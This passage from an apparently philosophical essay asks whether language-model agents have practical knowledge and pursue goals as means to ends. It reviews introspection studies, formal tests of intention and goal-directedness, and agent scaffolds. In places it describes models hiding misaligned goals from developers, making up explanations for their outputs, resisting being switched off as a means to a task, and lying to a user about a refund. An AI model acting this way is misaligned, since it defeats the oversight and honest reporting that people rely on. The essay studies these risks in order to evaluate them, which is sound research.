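The counterexample seems to defeat the general thesis, but not the weaker claim that someone acting intentionally must know at least something about what he is doing. Davidson's man knows that he is writing and that he is trying to make copies. If he didn't know even that, we would hesitate to say he was doing anything intentionally. Similarly, Marta's assistant could intentionally ask for a refund without knowing whether the email had arrived, but it could hardly do so without any idea that it was writing to someone.

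Schwenkler thinks the man's knowledge is still practical when it comes from the gauge, because the man uses it to guide his pumping. On this view, a model that reads its own words as it writes an email could also have practical knowledge, provided it uses what it reads to make the email what it set out to write. Anscombe would disagree, because she does not count anything learned by observation as practical knowledge.

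### "Did you mean to say that?"

In one experiment, Lindsey comes close to asking Anscombe's question. Lindsey gives a model a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and tells it to answer immediately with the word it thinks about when reading the sentence. Lindsey then fills in the model's reply with a random word, such as "bread", and asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Models typically answer, correctly, that it was an accident.

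A model could reach this answer in two ways. It could reread the sentence and infer that "bread" is an unlikely response, as any reader could. Or it could use what it had computed before the reply began, including its own prediction of the reply. To find out which, Lindsey changed the earlier computation and kept the text the same.

To get a pattern of activity that stands for "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activity just before it answered the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for a hundred other words. He then added this pattern to the model's activity while it processed the sentence, before the planted word appeared. Researchers call this concept injection. After the injection, the model accepted "bread" as the word it had meant.

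Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of a sentence and a planted word. A second model judged the answers to measure an "apology rate", the share of trials in which the tested model called its reply accidental. In Claude Opus 4.1, injecting the matching concept lowered this rate significantly, but only in a range of layers centred just past the middle of the network. Lindsey also injected an unrelated concept to check that the disturbance alone did not cause the effect. Injecting the matching concept after the planted word, while the model was processing the question about whether it had meant it, had no similar effect. The model could still copy out the sentence, so the injection had not simply overwritten what it read.

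Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, the most capable of the nine released models, showed the largest drops in apology rate, and many of the others showed smaller drops. Lindsey compared the models using the layer and injection strength that worked best for each, so the comparison measures what they can do under favourable conditions.

The late-injection control is strong evidence that the model compares the planted word with something stored earlier, but it is less clear that the stored thing is an intention. Lindsey injected the concept over the words of the sentence, which may have led the model to treat the sentence as related to bread. "Bread" would then have been a sensible answer whether or not the model had been about to give it. Lindsey suggests a modest mechanism that checks each word against an earlier prediction, which would help in predicting any text. Anscombe's detective could make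 the same kind of check: if he had written "butter" and then saw margarine in the basket, he would notice the mismatch without ever having wanted butter.

The comparison with the detective does not quite fit a post-trained assistant, because its predictions about its own reply normally determine the reply. A record of such a prediction is closer to a record of what the system was going to do. (The experiments on planted topics in *From Simulation to Enaction* likewise suggest that Llama compares its reply with stored activity.) But even if the stored state was an intention, the model was only remembering it, whereas practical knowledge is about what someone is doing now and helps to bring it about. In Lindsey's experiment, the researcher put the word "bread" in the reply and the injected pattern had no part in producing it, yet the model accepted the act as its own.

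To test for practical knowledge, researchers would have to check whether what the system takes itself to be doing affects what it does, and not only the reverse. They could change the assistant's representation of its task from "polite request" to "final warning" halfway through an email and see whether the rest of the email changed to match. Or they could insert a threat into the draft and see whether the assistant removed it or began to describe the email as threatening.

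### Noticing an injected concept

Lindsey also told models that he could inject "thoughts" into their network and would do so in half of the trials, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. To succeed, a model had to report an injection before mentioning the concept, so that it could not have learned of the injection from its own words, and then identify the concept. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models reported one.

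After an injection of "ocean", the model gave one of its odder failed replies, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of positive answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the concept. The model detected injections best at a layer about two thirds of the way through the network, but injecting at that layer had no effect in the experiment with planted words. A model may therefore use quite different mechanisms to detect injections and to disown words, and evidence about one ability is not evidence about the other.

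Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection test in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, using 821 concepts and two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of its coherent replies and Llama in 32%, and neither gave any false alarms in the unaltered runs. But they named the right concept in at most 14% and 13% of replies, respectively. Three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without reliable access to what it is, and then make up the concept they name.

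The controls also show that the injected model tends to agree with strange suggestions. At one of the settings where detection worked well, an injected Qwen reported 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% of coherent replies it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes to the real question more often than to either of these, so a general tendency to say yes does not explain the whole result at that setting. That tendency might explain the result at many other layers, where the model was just as likely to report an injection in a different model as in itself.

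In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) report a result that fits less well with the idea that detection ignores content. They injected a concept into a 32-billion-weight Qwen model only while it processed the first turn of a conversation, and stopped before asking the model about it. With a plain prompt, the probability of a "yes" was 0.3%. Adding a document that explained how a model might access its earlier states raised this to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Activity in the later layers also carried information about which of nine concepts had been injected. The readings pointed to "programming" almost every time and never to "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that injecting a concept makes it a more probable answer anyway, so the model could pick it from a list without recognising it as injected.

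In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma3-27B detects injected concepts. Some features, which they call gates, promote the answer "no" by default. Others respond to many kinds of injection and suppress the gates, so that the model can answer "yes". Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers. The base version of Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo-3.1, the ability appeared with training on preferences between replies, not with training on examples of good replies. The mechanism is therefore more than a single direction that favours "yes", but it only signals that something is out of place.

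Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for that to count as introspection. The model must have privileged access, so that nobody could give the same answer from the input alone. It must also represent its own states as states, by registering "my normal processing was altered". A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever activity exceeded a threshold would detect injections well and satisfy the first condition, but not the second.

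They first challenged a test in which a model learns from examples to predict labels that researchers have derived from its own internal activity. When the labels came from the main directions in which the activity varied, a simple classifier that saw only the input did at least as well as the model. The model did little better than always choosing the more common label when the labels followed an arbitrary direction unrelated to the text's meaning. So success at the original task did not require access to internal states.

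For the injection test, Singh and colleagues added a condition called "gaslight", which leaves the network unchanged but tells the model in the prompt that it is obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported an injected thought in this condition too. Even when the prompt offered "the input was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models could not tell prompt manipulation from injection. Singh and colleagues could not run this test on the Claude models that Lindsey used. They claim only that success at detecting injections is insufficient evidence of introspection, not that models lack it.

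A general mechanism for detecting unusual states would explain the injection results, but it does not easily explain the planted-word experiment. Such a mechanism should respond to any injected concept, but the apology rate fell further when the injected concept matched the planted word. The planted-word experiment is therefore better evidence that models retain something specific about what they were going to write.

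### Telling its own turns from inserted ones

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that a model might well have written, which is harder to disown than a random word. They started with 1,527 harmless choices, such as indie games or blockbuster games, and kept those where a given model chose the same option across seven rewordings. They then inserted an argument for one of the options into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn, and asked the model whether someone else had inserted any of its text.

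When the inserted text argued against the model's usual choice, Claude Opus 4.5 detected it in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where it appeared. The model never denied writing text that it had written. The strongest prompting that Wang and colleagues tried raised its detection of inserted reasoning to 95%, so the lower figures partly reflect how they prompted the model.

They also measured resistance, meaning that the model returned to its usual choice despite the insertion. This resembles what Anscombe's account leads us to expect of someone who has pressed the wrong button and corrects the mistake. But across models, resistance was almost uncorrelated with detection (0.08). When the planted text was in an earlier turn, Opus 4.5 returned to its own preference without identifying the insertion in 28% of cases. When the text was at the start of the answer, it identified the insertion but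 followed it anyway, also in 28% of cases. A person corrects a slip *because* she knows what she meant to do, whereas in these models detection depended mainly on differences in writing style, and resistance mainly on conflict with the model's preferences.

Longer and more realistic records introduced misleading cues. On programming tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim a run as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost every run, including most of its own successful ones. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in GPT-5.2's messages. When Wang and colleagues gave all the models the same conversations and replaced some of the turns, Opus 4.6 did best, rating a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time (guessing would give 50%). But when the prompt only told models to continue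 such a conversation, they almost never remarked on the replaced turn.

Newer models may well do better. But a model could do this task perfectly by learning to recognise its own style, much as Marta might recognise her handwriting on an old letter without knowing what she had been trying to achieve by writing it.

### Stated reasons and real causes

A system may know that it produced an output and still be wrong about why. In the experiment with planted words, "bread" came to mind because a researcher had put it there, but Opus 4.1 made up another reason and then withdrew it as too strange. It gave a more plausible false explanation for another planted word and kept to it.

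People make up reasons too. In a 1977 review, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned position when explaining the choice. Turpin and colleagues found something similar in language models in 2023. They gave models example questions whose right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their written reasoning hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

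Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found a different kind of mismatch in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the network estimated the rough size of the sum and separately worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. A model can have practical knowledge without knowing how its network computes a sum, just as Marta can without knowing about her muscles. But carrying the one is a step that a person takes on purpose, and the model reported taking it when it had not.

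Some self-reports are accurate. Plunkett and colleagues trained two OpenAI models to choose between options using randomly selected weights for their features. The models could report those weights quite accurately without seeing their own choices, and training in self-report made the reports more accurate. But the models may have been reporting stored knowledge about how they tend to choose, rather than awareness of a choice as they make it. Similarly, Marta may know that she generally cares more about price than colour and still be wrong about why she bought a particular kettle.

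### What a system's own account is worth

A system that fails these tests may still be dangerous, since the arguments about dangerous agents do not depend on practical knowledge. A system that pursued a goal it could not report would be harder to supervise, because people could not learn its plans by asking, even if it never tried to deceive them.

The failures do limit how much we can learn from a denial. At one injection strength, Gemma reported 10.8% of the injections and gave no false alarms. Suppose that someone has tampered with half of all runs in this way. If the model reports nothing, the probability that someone tampered with this run falls only from 50% to

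(0.5 × 0.892) / (0.5 × 0.892 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%

Post-training contributes to the problem by teaching models to deny having thoughts or inner states. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in the network's activity that produces refusals, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. A denial would then lower the probability to about 28%. So developers can make a model's reports more informative, but with some false alarms.

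Better self-knowledge would not automatically make a model's self-reports more trustworthy. Lindsey warns that a model with real access to its own states might recognise that its goals differ from those its developers intended, and learn to hide this. He suggests that interpretability research may then have to focus on building lie detectors to check models' self-reports.

If Marta's assistant explains that it threatened the shop because her message sounded urgent, an investigator can treat this as a hypothesis and test it by running the task again with a calmer message. If the assistant still makes the threat, the explanation was probably wrong.

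## Are outputs chosen as means to an end?

Running a task again with one thing changed can also reveal what a step was for. When asked why he is pumping, Anscombe's man at the pump says he is doing it to fill the tank, and filling the tank to poison the people in the house. If this is true, we can predict how he would respond to changes. If he learned that the pipe to the house had burst, he would stop pumping or mend the pipe. If he learned that the people had moved out, he would stop even if the pipe was sound. But if a cloud stopped his arm from casting a shadow on the rock, he would carry on, because he was not pumping to make a shadow.

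This suggests a test that works even on an agent that cannot explain itself: change whether a step leads to a result, and see whether the step changes. With Marta's assistant, we could break the connection between the email and the money, for example by having the shop announce that it ignores emails and accepts complaints only through an online form. Or we could supply the money in advance, so that the £40 arrives before the assistant writes. A holiday auto-reply would send its email in both cases. An assistant that fills in the form in the first case and sends nothing in the second behaves as if it emails shops to get the money. (The rhyming study applied the same idea inside a network, where replacing the planned rhyme also changed the words leading up to it.)

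### Learning from what an output leads to

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, treats this connection between means and ends as the mark of agency. He starts from a theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske. On this theory, a bird acts when it has learned to peck at red pellets because something in its visual system indicates them. Butlin objects that the theory would also count AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as acting. AlexNet learned to output "panda" in response to pictures of pandas, but it does not seem to be pursuing anything. Its labels don't affect which picture comes next, and even if they did, its training would not take that into account.

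Butlin therefore adds that a system is an agent only if it learned to produce its outputs through a process sensitive to their instrumental value. Such a process uses information about how outputs change later inputs, and it works to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode, not just after one output.

Reinforcement learning meets this condition. Butlin's main example is a program that learned to play Atari games by a method called Q-learning. The program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect after taking step a in situation s. After each step, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of an error:

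R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward it has just received, γ is a discount on later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate of the value of the best step in the new situation.

Suppose Marta's assistant learned in this way. It can look up her order number, which earns no reward, and then send an email quoting the number, which gets a refund and earns a reward of 10. All the estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each adjustment adds half the error. In the first episode, the estimate for looking up the number stays at zero, while the estimate for sending the email rises to 5. In the second episode, the error for looking up the number is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so that estimate rises to 2.25. The assistant now tends to look up order numbers because doing so leads to a refund, although the lookup itself has never earned a reward.

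Base models fail Butlin's test because the text in pretraining is fixed, so they can't learn to exploit the effects of their outputs on later inputs. Butlin points out that this is easy to miss because, when a base model writes a long text, its outputs do affect its later inputs, even though they never did during training.

A similar argument in AI safety doesn't rely on a theory of agency. It is misleading to describe a predictor as an agent that values accurate predictions. A program that is rewarded only after thousands of moves in a game has to learn a policy that consists almost entirely of intermediate steps. But a predictor is graded immediately after each output, so its training does little to teach it to take intermediate steps toward a good grade.

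On this argument, the name of the training method matters less than how much room the method leaves for intermediate steps. Developers could train a predictor by reinforcement learning, rewarding each accurate forecast, and get much the same predictor at greater expense. Grading a long passage as a whole, and giving the early words credit for the later ones, would leave more room for intermediate steps. Requiring the model to collect clues and trick gatekeepers before submitting a forecast would leave far more.

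The argument seems right about pretraining, but it applies only to the network's outputs as forecasts, not to the characters the network portrays or any planning inside it.

### Whether post-training is enough

Post-training on feedback may change the answer. Millière and Buckner, summarising a later article by Butlin, write that many language-model agents arguably meet his standard, particularly after training on human preferences or with added memory. They also report that Butlin sets a higher standard for having desires, which requires a system to use its goals in practical reasoning and to have acquired a coherent set of them through learning.

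The case that outputs are chosen as means to an end is strongest for models trained on whole tasks with tools. A web search earns no reward in itself, but it changes what the model reads next, and success at the end of the task makes similar searches more likely.

Whether a chat assistant trained on ratings of single replies chooses its outputs as means to an end depends on what we count as one output. According to Butlin, a system that only learns which of several slot machines pays best is not an agent, because its choice doesn't change the situation it faces next. Training on ratings resembles this case if the output is the whole reply. But if the output is a single token, each token changes the next input, and training on a good rating reinforces the opening words for the ending they made possible. Counting tokens fits how the network works, since it computes new probabilities for each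 one. Even then, the training may only teach the model to choose openings that lead to well-rated endings, which doesn't show that it chooses words for their effect on something outside the text, such as a shop.

Butlin's criterion also classifies some systems differently from the arguments about dangerous agents. He holds that a trained system remains an agent after its learning stops, because its outputs still come from the right kind of history, and that a planner working entirely from a model its programmers supplied isn't an agent, because it has learned nothing. Yet such a planner might find a new way to get the £40 as soon as the old way failed, while the trained system might only repeat a habit. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, makes a more useful distinction among reinforcement learners. He argues that those that search ahead with a model of their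 environment are capable of something we may reasonably call action for reasons.

### Calculating whether the assistant intends the refund

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) says, roughly, that an agent intends to cause a result by an act if some other act would be just as good for the agent, provided that the other act was guaranteed to have the same result. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, so if they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, because he would lose his reason for starting the fire if the payout were guaranteed, but not if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

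The formal definition uses a structural causal influence model, a diagram of causes and effects with three kinds of variables: the agent's decisions, utilities (the quantities the agent tries to increase) and chance variables. All the randomness comes from background variables, and a "setting" assigns a value to every one of them. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing a decision based on what the agent observes.

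By this definition, an agent that follows π intentionally causes an outcome O in a given setting if we can find a set of variables Y, which includes O, and an alternative policy π̂ such that

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y as it would be under π]

U is total utility and E denotes expected value. On the right-hand side, the agent follows the alternative policy, but we fix each variable in Y to the value it would have had under π. We need not fix a variable in every setting, but we must fix O in the setting in question. No smaller choice of variables or settings may satisfy the inequality. This requirement excludes side effects.

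Suppose that sending Marta's email costs the assistant 1 in utility and a refund is worth 10. The chance of a refund is 0.8 if it sends the email and 0.1 if it doesn't. The expected utilities are

send: 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7

don't send: 0.1 × 10 = 1

don't send, with the refund as it would be after sending: 0.8 × 10 = 8

Guaranteeing the same refund outcomes would remove the assistant's reason for sending the email, since 8 is at least 7. The assistant therefore intends the refund.

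The email also creates an entry in the shop's log. If we fix only the log entry as it would be after sending, not sending still yields 1, which is less than 7. If we fix both the refund and the log entry, not sending yields 8, but it also yields 8 if we fix the refund alone, so the smallest set leaves out the log entry. The assistant therefore doesn't intend the log entry, even if it knew sending the email would create one.

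The result would be different if the shop's staff learned of complaints only by reading the log. Guaranteeing the entry would then raise the chance of a refund to 0.8, and not sending would yield 8. The assistant would intend the entry as a means to the refund. Ward and colleagues prove that an intended outcome must lie on a causal path from the agent's decision to its utility. In one of their examples, a robot intends to acquire beans and operate an espresso machine because it has to fetch coffee. For the same reason, it intends to resist anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee arrives, as arguments from instrumental convergence predict.

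The condition about settings matters because a shop might have paid without a complaint. Suppose that 10% of shops pay regardless, 70% pay only after a complaint and 20% never pay. Guaranteeing the refund for the 70% alone raises the value of not sending from 1 to 8. So the assistant intentionally causes a refund only if the shop is in that 70%. If the shop would have paid anyway, the assistant got the refund it wanted but did not cause it.

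### Telling a model that it has already succeeded

The calculation requires knowing the assistant's utilities and its beliefs about the shop, and nobody can read these directly from a language model. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second definition that uses only behaviour, in which an observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the system changes its policy. They prove that the two definitions agree if the system would choose the best policy after any such intervention, and if it follows its original policy instead of the alternative only when the original is strictly better.

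Ward and colleagues demonstrated the test on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call an ambulance and not to treat themselves. When the message added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The researchers take this change as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help.

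In another demonstration, GPT-4 was told to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped if the user had already mentioned a banana but continued if the user mentioned an apple instead. When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say "monkey" and then moved on to "banana".

These demonstrations show the pattern we would expect if outputs were chosen as means to an end, and the apple control shows that not every new fact changes the behaviour. But the researchers guaranteed an outcome by adding words to the prompt, and a predictor's forecast also changes with the prompt. If Anscombe's detective heard that the shopper had already bought butter, he would stop expecting the shopper to buy it. The banana game shows that *something* in or behind the text aims to get the user to say "banana",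 but not whether it is the network, the character it plays or the person who wrote the instructions.

Ward and colleagues also describe a case in which the test seems to give the wrong answer. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but it refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives.

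Perhaps GPT-4 did not at first recognise what the instructions were for. In that case, it resembles a man who, on his way to murder his uncle, runs over a pedestrian without realising that the pedestrian is his uncle. He doesn't kill his uncle intentionally. Or perhaps GPT-4 did recognise the instructions, and the explicit mention of C-4 made avoiding harm outweigh being helpful. Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. With Marta's assistant, it would be better to put £40 in her account and let the assistant find it than to announce the refund in the prompt.

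### Changing what the outputs do

We can also change which outputs produce the result, instead of supplying the result ourselves. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent as, roughly, a system that would switch to a different policy if its outputs began to have different effects. The paper also gives an algorithm for finding such systems from experimental data, so that researchers don't have to assume which parts of a system are agents.

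A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating when a room gets cold. If someone rewired the heater to blow cold air, the thermostat would keep turning it on and the room would get colder. The thermostat alone doesn't adapt, so by this definition it is not an agent. The thermostat together with an engineer who checks on it might be one, because the engineer would fix the wiring.

The question of how much time a system has to adapt also arises for language models. If shops began to ignore polite emails and pay only after firm ones, developers might retrain the model over several months, and it would have adapted with their help. An assistant that reads a shop's automatic rejection and rewrites its email within a minute has adapted without them. As with the bank forecasters, someone who wants to stop an agent should worry more about faster adaptation.

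By this definition, the Scientist AI would not be an agent, because its training would not lead it to steer people differently if they began reacting differently to its answers.

### Scoring goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' definition only sorts systems into agents and non-agents. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a score for how much attributing goals to a system helps to predict what it does. The score is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior.

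In their simplest example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. To avoid assuming that only perfect agents have goals, MacDermott and colleagues compare the mouse with a whole family of imaginary mice that want the cheese but differ in competence. One of these mice makes choice d in situation s with a probability proportional to

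exp(β × E[U | d, s])

where U is the utility of getting the cheese and β is the mouse's competence. At β = 0 the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always goes to the cheese. The score is the average log-probability that the best-fitting imaginary mouse gives to the real mouse's choices, minus the same figure for random guessing:

(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2) − log 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

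A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that wanders at random scores 0. If only one of two complaint procedures works at each shop, an assistant that picks the right one 80% of the time would score 0.19 for getting refunds.

The score measures how strongly a system's behaviour indicates a goal. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese predicts its movements just as well. Reaching an easy goal gives a lower score than reaching a hard one, because many aimless policies would also reach the easy one. A system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect.

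The score also depends on which outcomes we measure. Any system with fixed responses looks perfectly goal-directed if we suppose its goal is to produce exactly those responses. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would not be very informative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text. We have to choose an outcome that the text could affect, such as the refund. If the system is pursuing an outcome we didn't measure, its score may be misleadingly low.

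Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems like these that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In one of their examples, a mouse is in a corridor with no cheese, so searching for cheese looks the same as wandering. In another, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues' theorem gives a score of zero when the mouse can't affect the outcome, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score. These examples don't seem to undermine the score if it measures evidence of a goal, because we can't learn what the mouse wants when its actions make no difference. They do show that a score of zero doesn't prove the mouse has no goal.

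Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. Marta's assistant might be pursuing £40, a message from the shop promising £40, or a satisfied reply from Marta. These three usually occur together, so the same behaviour fits them all. But an assistant that pursues a satisfied reply might lie to Marta about the refund. We can distinguish the three by testing the assistant in cases where they don't occur together, but there will always be further descriptions we have not tested.

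Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the method assumes a single agent in an otherwise passive world. If two mice compete for the cheese, one may walk away from it as a bluff, and we can't interpret its move without knowing what it expects the other to do. The calculations soon become impractical. The same problem arises when an assistant negotiates with the shop's own assistant.

They conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. That seems true, but it is a weaker objection than it sounds, because Dennett's view already ties attributing goals to useful prediction. Someone worried about shutdown can choose shutdown as the outcome to measure, and a high score would be a useful warning even if other descriptions of the goal fit equally well.

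An agent may fail at a task because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, which complicates all such measures. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by estimating a model's abilities from its performance on subtasks, then checking how fully it uses them in the full task. Suppose an assistant can find order numbers when asked, but doesn't look for them when pursuing a refund. By this measure, it is less goal-directed than an assistant that can't find order numbers but uses all the abilities it does have.

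### A key with no door

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* directly tested whether a model chooses its outputs as means to an end. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid. The model had to reach a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged in size from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 and in layout from no walls to a full maze.

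The share of optimal steps fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% with no walls to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests the model was responding to the task rather than to a familiar layout.

In one test, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model had to fetch a key first. It took the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model took it in only 17% of runs. So most of its key-collecting depended on the key being useful, as we would expect of a means to an end.

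The remaining 17% look more like a habit. Even when the model did not pick up the useless key, it sometimes moved towards it, and 75% of its suboptimal steps in these grids were towards the key. In other grids, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model took the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions did not fully suppress this association. So an output can be partly a means to the current goal and partly a continuation of a familiar pattern.

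They also looked for the model's map of the grid in its internal activity. A small neural network trained to read this activity identified the contents of squares about 70% of the time. It tended to place the model and the goal close to their true positions but was worse at locating walls. On average, 57.9% of the model's mistaken steps would have been optimal if this rough map had been accurate, so some of them may have been attempts to reach the goal using a wrong map.

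Other results weaken this interpretation. At every grid size, the model's steps fitted the real grid slightly better than they fitted the decoded map, so the map can't be an exact record of what guided the model. When the researchers altered the activity at a single layer, in the positions where they had read the map, the model's choices did not change. The choices changed only when they altered all the layers at once, either at the words describing the grid or just before the answer. The information was present, but the experiment did not show that the model used it in the decoded form.

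The activity also contained some information about future steps. Before the model began to reason in text, a decoder predicted its next step correctly 41.5% of the time and all of its next five steps 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing all five at random. After the reasoning, the decoder predicted the next step correctly 66.5% of the time, but longer sequences became harder to decode. These results come from one small model that was given the whole grid, and the best current models are far more capable.

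### Imitations of a goal-seeker

A system can pass tests like these by copying something that pursues a goal. Butlin discusses a system trained to reproduce the recorded outputs of a reinforcement learner, so that the two behave alike in the recorded situations. He argues that the copy is not an agent because its training did not depend on what its outputs lead to. For judging danger, this history matters mainly because it helps predict what the copy will do in situations that the records don't cover.

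We can't tell a system that plans from a copy until conditions differ from those in the training data. For example, if the shop replaces email with a procedure that appears nowhere in the records, a system that plans can look for a way to use it, while a copy may go on sending emails because the original did.

Testing a system under new conditions can also show that it has a different goal from the one it seemed to have, rather than no goal at all. In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. Ward and colleagues describe experiments in which an agent trained on levels with the coin always at the far right learned to run to the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. It still avoided obstacles competently, so it wasn't aimless. Another agent, trained with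 coins in many positions, collected them wherever they were. On the original levels, both agents would have seemed to be pursuing the coin. A more powerful system that competently pursued the wrong goal would be more dangerous than one that clumsily imitated pursuing the right goal.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score has this weakness, because it reflects only the situations a system happens to meet. Two almost identical systems can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different places. The researchers suggest that deliberately changing the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, might help distinguish true goals from ones that merely fit the behaviour so far.

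Language models make this especially difficult because their training data contains so many accounts of people pursuing goals. When an email bounces, people often try an online form, so a model that does the same may be continuing a familiar story. Suppose a real goal-seeker and an imitation each get past a familiar obstacle 90% of the time. Success then gives us no reason to favour either explanation. Now suppose that the goal-seeker gets past an unfamiliar obstacle 80% of the time and the imitation 20%. If we start with even odds and the system gets past two such obstacles, independently of each other, the probability that it is a goal-seeker rises to

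(0.5 × 0.8²) / (0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2²) ≈ 94%

So the obstacles should be ones nobody has written about. For example, the shop could require customers to write their order numbers backwards, and explain this only on a page the assistant has to find. Making a familiar step harmful would also help, perhaps with a rule that a second email cancels the complaint. An imitation of ordinary customers would probably send the second email anyway.

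A good enough imitation would pass these tests too. But to predict how a determined customer would deal with a rule that no customer has ever met, a network has to work out which steps would satisfy the rule. It is then selecting steps because they lead to the refund. If a scaffold carries out those steps, the shop is dealing with much the same system as if the network wanted the money itself. The imitation may still be easier to stop, because its goal depends on a prompt that describes a determined customer. We could test this by changing the description halfway through the task, before the refund is paid, and seeing whether the system keeps trying to get it.

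## Judging a model that runs with tools

When Marta's assistant asks the shop for her £40, the network supplies only text, and the scaffold turns some of that text into actions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the paper's word for the scaffold. Knowing what each stage of the loop contributes helps in judging what such a system does.

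### One turn of the loop

The loop starts when the scaffold combines Marta's request with a list of tools, some standing instructions and any notes from earlier sessions into a prompt, and feeds it to the network. The prompt describes a goal. That description alone doesn't give the system a goal, but it determines which goal the rest of the loop will serve, if it serves any.

Next, the network generates a proposed tool call containing the shop's address and the message. Nothing outside the computer has changed, so the assistant is still in the same position as the one that only drafts emails. A scaffold can keep it in that position by asking Marta to approve each call before running it.

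The scaffold then runs the tool, which sends the letter to the shop. Running the tool adds an effect on the world but no purpose, because the scaffold would also send a poem if the network put one in the right format.

The mail server reports that the message arrived or bounced, and the shop may reply. The scaffold adds these results to the network's input as feedback. The weights stay the same, so the system learns from a result only in the sense that the result is now in its input. Long tasks depend heavily on this feedback. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) points out that errors can pile up when no person is there to catch them. It gives the example of an imagined agent that makes a cake with 98% accuracy and still puts a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If each of fifty steps goes right 98% of the time and nothing corrects the mistakes, the whole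 task succeeds in only 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36% of runs.

Feedback makes a difference only through the next step. Suppose the shop replies that it accepts complaints only through an online form. The network might propose filling in the form, sending the same email again or giving up. The scaffold guarantees a next step, but not one that suits the reply. If the system has means-end structure, it will show in whether the next step suits the reply.

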